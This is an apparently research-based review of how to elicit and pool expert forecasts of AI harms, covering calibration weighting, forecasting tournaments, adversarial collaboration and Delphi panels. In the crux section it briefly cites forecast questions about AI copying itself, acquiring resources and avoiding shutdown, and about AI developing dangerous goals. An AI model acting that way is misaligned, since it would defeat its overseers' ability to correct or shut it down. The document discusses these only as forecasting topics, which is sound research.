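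Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated judges, about 5% of whom should score below 0.05. With 20 strongly related questions, 25% did, and 68% did with 100, because the score counted each extra question as independent evidence when it mostly repeated the others. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 on the scale Calleo uses, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

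Real studies have the same problem. Calleo examined three whose seed questions covered similar quantities in several regions and periods:

| Study | Seed questions | Estimated effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 |

In the oil study, the standard method gave all the weight to one expert, whose calibration score was 0.011. The correction raised that score to 0.107 and gave a second expert 16.5% of the weight. But the second expert's inclusion depended on how Calleo modelled the links between questions. When many true answers come out higher than a panel expected, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the judges share a bias or one unexpected event raised many of the answers.

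Calleo also recalculated the scores in 45 published studies under various assumed design effects. About 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. With a design effect of 2, the share fell to about 53%. More than 5% of the total weight shifted between experts in 44% of the studies, but a different expert received the most weight in only 9%. Many experts may therefore be better calibrated than their scores suggest.

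The corrected scores did not improve the pooled forecasts. When the dependence between questions was strongest and half of the judges were miscalibrated, Calleo's performance-weighted pool without a cut-off had 83% of the error of an equally weighted pool if it used the ordinary scores, and 86% if it used the corrected ones. The ordinary scores penalised every judge too much, but they penalised the miscalibrated judges most. The correction is still worthwhile if the organisers use the scores to set a cut-off or to tell judges that they failed.

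The cut-off itself hurt accuracy more in these simulations. With the standard method for choosing it, the pool relied on the equivalent of fewer than two judges and was hardly better than equal weighting on new questions. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19%. Colson and Cooke had found that choosing the best cut-off improved results in-sample, where such tuning would be expected to look good. Organisers who want performance weights should at least try them without a cut-off.

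Shared causes also weaken the evidence from cross-validation. If a single surprise affects all the fraud questions, dividing them at random puts its effects in both the questions used to set the weights and the questions used to test them. Judges who happened to anticipate the surprise will do well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions together when dividing them. Without a test that does this, it's hard to tell how well the result of 42 wins out of 49 would carry over to new circumstances.

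### Panels of language models

AI systems can also serve as judges, and they are much easier to test than people. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) weighted language models by their performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each model gave a probability for every possible answer. The study used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the other 80% to test the pool.

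Zheng and Zhang's "Cooke-style" method averages the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct answers, then converts that average into a weight. Unlike Cooke's method, it doesn't use a p-value, an information score or a cut-off. In the standard version, the weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a model that always gives the correct answer a 90% probability has three times the weight of one that always gives it 30%. Confident mistakes lower the weight sharply. If the first model gave the correct answer only a 1% probability on one question in ten, its geometric mean would fall from 90% to 57%.

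The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that each approach answered correctly. The last row covers only economics questions. The panel for that row had three real models and five simulated judges that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics.

| Panel | Best single model | Equal weighting | Cooke-style weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
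| Seven models of mixed quality | 88.0 | 83.8 | 87.8 |
| Three models and five corrupted judges | – | 67.4 | 88.9 |

The weights made a modest difference when all the models were good and a large difference when some were very bad. The weighted panel of seven did no better than the best model alone on MMLU-Pro, and slightly better on MMLU (94.3% against 93.5%). Organisers may gain little from pooling if they already know which judge is best, but often they don't know.

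Giving each model a separate weight in each subject also helped. The panel with corrupted judges got 88.9% of the economics questions right with separate weights, compared with 84.7% with a single weight for all subjects. A similar approach might suit a panel on AI harms, where a fraud investigator could have more weight on harm B (AI-written savings fraud) and an adolescent psychologist more weight on harm A (teenagers' dependence on a chatbot).

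But Zheng and Zhang had two advantages that a panel on AI harms would lack. They could ask the models hundreds of questions, and their seed questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions. Accuracy in the panel of seven rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty, but few human experts would answer fifty questions on each harm they were judging.

### What a panel on AI harms would need

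The Classical Model's record comes mainly from physical, biological and medical questions, and Zheng and Zhang tested AI systems on exam questions rather than on the harms they cause. Neither the record nor their study shows that performance weighting would improve estimates of AI harms.

Organisers could plausibly try calibration weighting on Harm B. They could ask judges to predict the fraud losses that next month's figures will report, the median loss per victim, or the share of complaints that mention a cloned voice. These can be measured, and predicting them draws on knowledge that a judge would need for a five-year forecast. The organisers should mix countries, years and types of fraud, and record these details for each question so that they can estimate the effective number of questions.

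Suitable seed questions are harder to find for Harm A. A forthcoming survey might report how many teenagers use companion chatbots every day, which would make a good seed question about use. But a judge's answer would be much weaker evidence of whether they can predict if a dependent fifteen-year-old will still be isolated at twenty. For an unprecedented catastrophe, organisers have no close equivalent to ask about and would have to assume that skill at forecasting AI progress or nearer events carries over.

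Testing the judges also takes work. Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on the best seed questions can take longer than writing them, and that the main obstacle is finding analysts who understand the mathematics well enough to explain it to the people in charge. Colson and Cooke suggest that organisers could run cross-validation on their own panel and consider equal weights if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights. Once the judges had taken the test, publishing both the performance-weighted and equal-weighted results would take little extra work and would show readers how much the weighting changes the result.

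Organisers should use the weights only for factual estimates, because valuations have no true answers to test against. If they applied Carla's and Dan's weights to a whole severity score, Carla's opinion of how bad a teenager's lost year is would count about 80 times as much as Dan's, because she was better at estimating quantities like fraud losses.

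## Forecasting records of people who judge AI risk

If organisers knew who forecasts AI harms best, they could give those people's estimates more weight. The closest thing to a test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute has now scored some of the forecasts, but the scores don't show that anyone's view of AI catastrophe deserves extra weight.

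### The 2022 tournament

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. *Superforecasters* are people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, where most questions were about geopolitics over the next year or two. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

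Over four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and their written reasons. The organisers offered prizes for good reasons as well as rewards for accuracy. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median estimates of AI risk:

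| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither side much.

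The expert medians come from only about 30 people, who may not be typical of AI researchers. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

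Reciprocal scores measure how well someone understands the crowd's views, so they are a useful basis for weights only if the crowd is right. Weighting by these scores would have lowered the panel's estimate, because the five AI experts who scored in the top fifth gave a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage on these scores came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say, and Hadshar suggests that they may simply know each other's views well.

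### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the results that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

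| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results give some reason to trust the experts more on AI. All four outcomes probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by less than 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the four outcomes are independent.

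The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, but the pattern suggests that specialists may tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which improves their scores only when that change happens.

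Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so pooling helped far more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

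The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. This matters for performance weighting, because a weighted average differs from a plain one only if weights and estimates are related:

weighted average − plain average = covariance of weights and estimates ÷ average weight

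If accurate and inaccurate judges give similar estimates of catastrophe, weighting by accuracy will not change a large panel's average much. In a small panel where two or three people receive most of the weight, it could still change the average a lot by chance.

The finding compares short-run accuracy with opinions about long-run risk. Nobody yet knows which of those opinions are accurate, so the finding doesn't show that short-run accuracy is useless for judging long-run risk. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Even so, Big Think reports that it will take 10 to 20 years to begin to learn whether people who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over long ones.

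### Views in 2026

Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts on how much AI will change the world. The institute now surveys a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched in June 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts from that summer with those from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap.

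On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster predicted that an AI system would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, in 2028. The median expert predicted 2030. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace. They expected that at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete at that success rate would take a human about three and a half hours, but an Anthropic model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

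These forecasts concern AI's abilities and the size of its impact, which could be good or bad. Panelists disagree about one question close to harm A (teenagers' dependence on a chatbot). About 68% of experts think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters, but neither group has a record of predicting anything like this.

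### Searching for cruxes

People who agree about how powerful AI will become can still disagree about how dangerous it is. In the institute's adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Yet the final median forecast for existential catastrophe by then was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried participants.

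The project ran in April and May 2023 and is described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, all chosen from tournament participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The worried participants were experts, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

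Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, then developed four into questions that participants spent about an hour on. All but one of the questions would resolve by 2030. For each, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and their estimate of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then worked out the estimate for a "no":

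estimate if no = (current estimate − chance of yes × estimate if yes) ÷ chance of no

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She also considers the question of whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and thinks there is a 35% chance that it will. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must be (20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65%, or 15.7%. The question's *value of information* is how much she should expect the answer to change her estimate, weighting each possible change by its likelihood. The organisers measured changes on a logarithmic scale, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% would count for more than one from 15% to 18%. They then compared the result with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question has about 2% of that value.

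A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much two people should expect the answer to a question to narrow or widen the gap between their forecasts. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents should expect the answer to reduce their gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. If the evaluators found these abilities, the sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1%, while the worried group's would be 25%.

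The 5% figure is for one question. The organisers didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, so the cruxes could explain more of the disagreement in combination. Consistency also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their estimates. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, for example, can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%.

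The quick forecasts may not be reliable either. One question was about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI-caused disasters, the second killing more people than the first. In the ten-minute version, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose to 37% if this happened. In the hour-long version it fell to 17%, perhaps because participants had time to consider how governments would respond. The organisers also made the wording more rigorous between versions, which could explain some of the change.

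Estimates moved little, and often for reasons unrelated to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from longer-term expectations and broader worldviews. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

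That conclusion fits the evidence, but the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how a typical panel would behave. The disagreement seems to have been mostly factual. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and warranted the same policy response.

### From a record to a weight

Giving someone extra weight on AI harms because of their forecasting record requires three assumptions:

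1. The questions they have already answered resemble the harm the panel is judging.
2. Their skill persists.
3. People who are good at predicting AI test scores are also good at predicting harm.

Forecasters' past records are a doubtful guide to their judgments about catastrophe by 2100, because they earned those records on much shorter-term questions. In the tournaments where superforecasters made their names, the average question was open for 214 days. In 2022, the end of the century was about 130 times as far away. Some skill does remain over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts beat simple base rates on some questions over 25 years, although they were much less accurate than over two years. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback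 is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Past records are a much safer guide to forecasts about fraud over the next five years.

Asking about catastrophe over a shorter period wouldn't help show which group forecasts better. Superforecasters put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and AI experts put it at 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.99% and the experts 99.65%. The result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.003, which is practically nothing.

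There is better evidence that forecasting skill persists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters stayed ahead over several years of geopolitical questions. That doesn't mean they will stay ahead of specialists on questions about AI. A commenter on the forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argues that the main study behind the claim that superforecasters beat experts made an unfair comparison, because it used different methods to combine the two groups' forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had no clear advantage over the experts despite their earlier success.

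The step from test scores to harm is the weakest. A judge could correctly predict that an AI system will pass a biology exam and still not know whether anyone will use it to start an epidemic, which also depends on who wants to, what materials they can get and how well the safeguards work. The participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have agreed that abilities alone are little evidence of harm. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not AI met the project's test for coding ability.

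Researchers can ask forecasters how likely a harm would be if AI reached a given ability. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then how that chance would change if language models passed certain tests. Experts thought the risk would rise substantially. Test results can show who was right about the models' abilities but not about the epidemic.

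The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress should count, to some extent, against their low estimates of risk. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now expects faster progress therefore has a reason to raise their estimate, but this correction would leave a sixfold gap between the groups. It also doesn't require organisers to give anyone extra weight.

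On present evidence, nobody's forecasting record justifies giving their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 extra weight. The case for weighting judges by their records is much better for harms that organisers can measure within a few years, provided they test the judges on those harms.

### Seed questions about harm

The institute has already started asking about harms as well as abilities. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked its panel to forecast financial losses from cybercrime and the chance of a smaller-scale AI harm event. Organisers could build a test around questions like these:

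| Seed question | What it would test | What it would not test |
|---|---|---|
| How much money will victims of cybercrime report losing next year? | Predicting the scale of reported fraud | How much of it involved AI, or what victims never report |
| How many incidents in next year's AI Incident Database will involve a chatbot encouraging self-harm? | Predicting which harms reach the news | How often such conversations happen |
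| What share of a chatbot's replies to suicidal users will its developer rate as acceptable in six months? | Predicting how fast companies fix known faults | What happens to the users |
| Of teenagers who use a companion chatbot daily and have few close friends, how many will still have few a year later? | Predicting how long isolation lasts | Whether the chatbot caused it, or how bad it is |
| How long a software task will AI complete with 80% success by December? | Predicting AI progress | Any harm |

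Incident counts need the most care, because a judge could predict the number of database entries perfectly and still be badly wrong about the number of people harmed. The question about teenagers would be the most useful for harm A, but it requires surveying the same people twice, so organisers would have to fund a survey or find one already under way.

They should also score every judge against a simple extension of the trend. Reported losses that have risen steadily for years will probably rise again, and a judge who predicts only that hasn't shown any skill. Questions are most informative when a judge has a reason to expect the trend to break, such as a new voice-cloning tool or a bank rule that delays large transfers.

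Finally, organisers could ask judges to forecast each quantity one, two and five years ahead. If a judge beats the trend at one year but not at two, there is little reason to give that judge extra weight on a five-year forecast.

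## Delphi rounds and what they have found about AI risk

Equal weighting and performance weighting combine answers the judges have already settled on. In a Delphi process, judges first see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Delphi doesn't require seed questions, so organisers can use it even for unprecedented harms. But the judges' answers can converge without becoming more accurate, and for most AI harms nobody can yet check whether accuracy has improved.

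### How the rounds work

Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Participants answer anonymously, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor without embarrassment, and nobody has to defend a first answer in public. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, usually with some of the reasons for them.

A stopping rule determines when the rounds end. Organisers can fix the number of rounds in advance, stop when answers hardly change between rounds, or carry on until enough judges agree. Waiting for agreement is risky, because judges who are tired of questionnaires can give in just to end the process. Judges also drop out, and if those who disagree with the majority leave first, the remaining panel will look more united than the original was.

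The *IDEA protocol* is a two-round variant whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Judges first study the question and privately give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. They then compare and discuss their answers, usually with a facilitator, before each gives a second private estimate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. It isn't meant to produce agreement. The organisers pool the final answers with a formula.

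People who talk to each other can clear up a misunderstanding in seconds, while classic Delphi takes a whole round to do it. But they lose some of the protection of anonymity, so a confident speaker can sway the group.

### Evidence on accuracy

Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of getting a judgment from a group. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of answers people gave separately in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods, such as having people write down their ideas before discussing them face to face.

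If Delphi and plain averaging were equally good, a result as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time. The result against group discussion could more easily be luck. Neither count shows how large the improvement was. Many of the experiments also used students answering general-knowledge questions, because the researchers needed answers they could check, whereas an AI panel consists of specialists forecasting events that mostly have no precedent. The review is a good reason to prefer Delphi to an unstructured meeting, but it gives less support for trusting the number a Delphi panel produces.

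### Learning and conforming

Suppose Ana first puts the likelihood of harm A, teenagers' dependence on a chatbot, at 0.8, then lowers it to 0.6 in the second round. She may have read Ben's comment about a survey she had overlooked, in which most heavy users lost interest within a year. Or she may have seen that the panel's average was 0.4 and not wanted to stand out. Her new number is the same in both cases, but she has learned something about teenagers only in the first.

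Ana can reasonably follow the average if she knows little about the subject and believes the others know more, because their average is then evidence. But if everyone reasons this way, the panel's final answers add little information to its first ones, and the narrower spread makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

Showing judges each other's reasons should help, because they can check a reason. Rowe and Wright's review describes their own experiment on this. People who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only statistics about the group's answers, but when they did change, they tended to become more accurate. Organisers who want a panel to learn would therefore do better to circulate arguments, although they may prefer averages if they mainly want it to converge.

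Harold Sackman, a RAND researcher, made the best-known attack on Delphi in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He complained that studies used badly designed questionnaires, seldom defined who counted as an expert and didn't test whether a second panel would give the same answers. He thought anonymity let people answer carelessly, and that feedback pushed them towards a consensus that organisers then presented as knowledge. Some of these are faults of poor studies rather than of Delphi itself. Conformity is harder to fix, since any feedback that shows judges what the majority thinks also puts some pressure on them to agree.

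Running two panels separately on the same questions partly tests whether discussion leads judges to the truth. If it does, both panels should reach similar answers.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest Delphi study of AI risk. They found experts through a database they had compiled, recommendations from participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or recommended by a participant, 163 completed the survey. The final panel of 272 covered 37 countries.

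The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. After the first round, participants saw charts of the panel's ratings, the anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. AI wrote at least some of the summaries, but experts could read the original comments, so they didn't have to rely on a summary that might leave out an awkward argument. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to keep an answer without reconsidering it.

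Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied widely between risks. 163 people claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems, but only 34 in environmental harm. For each risk, the experts split their 100 points once under each of two scenarios running to September 2030. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are without adding protections specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

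The table gives the panel's means for the five risks with the highest expected severity. "Catastrophe" is the top level of the rubric.

| Risk | Expected severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
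| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, expected severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but the panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly to avoid anchoring experts on particular figures, and they accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore doesn't estimate the effect of any specific law.

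The 18 risks also should not be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. Nobody asked the experts to estimate the overall chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high one, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition.

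Experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. AI users and people affected by AI decisions scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but the affected people scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Companies that build general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most. Among 14 sectors of the economy, experts considered information, national security and finance the most vulnerable.

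All 272 participants could choose up to three risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% selected, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5%.

### How much the panel agreed

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and a majority falling on the median itself. The methods section puts that majority at more than 60%, but the supplement puts it at more than 50%. If 50 experts rated an item and the median was 4, at least 45 had to answer 3, 4 or 5, and at least 31 had to answer 4 under the 60% threshold, or 26 under the 50% threshold.

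Experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median vulnerability of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. This is probably true, but the consensus rule affects the comparison. The median can be 5 only if about half the panel answered 5, so those items nearly pass the majority test automatically. An item can have a median of 3 even if the panel is spread evenly across all five answers. The 90% test, however, is harder to pass at the top of the scale, because only two answers lie within one point of 5, while three lie within one point of 3.

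Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity because they considered the usual thresholds unsuitable for answers given as probability distributions. They reported the panel's mean instead. The 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is therefore an average and does not show that the experts agreed on that figure.

The interval around the 21.5% mean, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the mean might have varied with a different draw of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. About 120 experts claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities, so an interval of that width implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. With a mean of 21.5%, this suggests that many experts gave a catastrophe a very low probability while a minority gave it a very high one, and that answers near the mean may have been fairly unusual.

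The paper doesn't report how far ratings moved between rounds, so it can't show whether the process reduced disagreement. The data are public, so someone could check. The published comments show individual experts learning. One raised their rating of education's vulnerability from "minimal" to "high" after reading others' comments. The expert explained that schools now use AI for tutoring, grading and monitoring exams, and that systems working together could leak or combine pupils' private records.

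Others did not adopt the majority's view. After seeing it, one expert still argued that regulators were only minimally responsible for dealing with fraud, because their job is to make others deal with it, and compared them to judges, whom nobody blames for crimes. Anonymity is meant to let experts disagree with the majority in this way.

### Which disagreements were about values

Saeri and colleagues describe the panel's disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, since better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They consider the disagreement about responsibility largely normative, meaning it concerns what people ought to do. More data won't settle, for example, whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do. On severity, experts disagreed most about the tails and differed sharply over how many points to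 put on catastrophe.

The study didn't test this sensible first guess, and its questions make the guess hard to test. Experts had to combine three judgments in a single responsibility rating: whether a group has an obligation to act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. Only the first is mainly about values. One expert rated cloud companies as highly responsible for biased AI because they decide which bias-detection tools to offer and at what price. Another expert could dispute that rating by showing that customers ignore such tools whatever they cost.

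Some disagreement about vulnerability arose because experts meant different things by "vulnerable", not because they disagreed about facts or values. The panel rated AI users as highly vulnerable to security attacks on AI systems. One expert objected that developers and the companies deploying AI are the ones attackers can reach, even if users suffer in the end. Both sides could agree on everything that happens in such an attack and still give different ratings. Three rounds of comments revealed this misunderstanding but did not resolve it.

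The disagreement over catastrophe looks more factual, partly because the rubric defines catastrophe in advance. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI catastrophe, neither side's views changed much.

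Even for familiar harms, experts seem to have started with different beliefs about how much harm was already occurring. One wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would pass the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe within five years, so this expert should have put nearly all the points on "catastrophic". Anyone who believed that current losses were a tenth as large, or that most of the scams would have happened without AI, should have put far fewer there. The organisers could have reduced this disagreement by giving everyone the same estimate of current losses before the first round.

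### Who was on the panel

The participants were specialists in AI risk, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Letting them rate only their own fields ensured that they knew something about each subject, but it may also have raised the estimates, since people often study a risk because it worries them. For example, cybersecurity specialists might overestimate the risk of cyberattacks, and labour economists might overestimate the risk of unemployment.

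Of the participants who gave their region, 79% came from North America or Europe. Only nine participants reported working for a frontier AI company, and 12 for a government. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

They also report that the panel's figures agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is weak support, because a true chance of 2% would be within a factor of ten of the panel's 20%, and a government would probably respond very differently to the two.

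The study is most useful for comparing risks that the same people rated under the same rules, and as a record of arguments. It is much weaker evidence that the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is about one in five.

### Estimating AI's contribution to cybercrime

Two studies from 2025 applied the IDEA protocol to much narrower questions. Both gave experts a starting estimate for a world without AI assistance and asked how it would change if criminals had AI systems of increasing ability. The organisers described each system's ability using tasks from tests of hacking skill, for example by telling experts that a certain puzzle was the hardest the AI could solve.

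Murray and colleagues ran the first study, a pilot published in March 2025, as a two-hour online workshop. Experts estimated the probability that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would succeed in creating and installing malware there. The starting estimate was 25%. For each of five puzzles, experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

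The experts estimated that the probability would rise to between 30% and 35% with the AI models then available, and to between 40% and 65% with an AI that could solve the hardest puzzles in the test. Murray and colleagues took the mean of the answers for each puzzle. They then fitted a curve linking the chance of success to the time the fastest human team had needed, giving less weight to puzzles on which the experts disagreed more.

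The organisers had divided the experts into two groups only to keep each discussion manageable, but this also made it possible to check one group's estimates against the other's, which a single panel does not allow. The table shows the published estimates for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

| Group | First estimates | Estimates after discussion | Change in mean |
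|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 52% to 58% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% to 33% |

Members of each group came to agree more with each other, but the gap between the two groups' means grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. Someone who saw only Group B would have thought discussion had settled the question at 33%.

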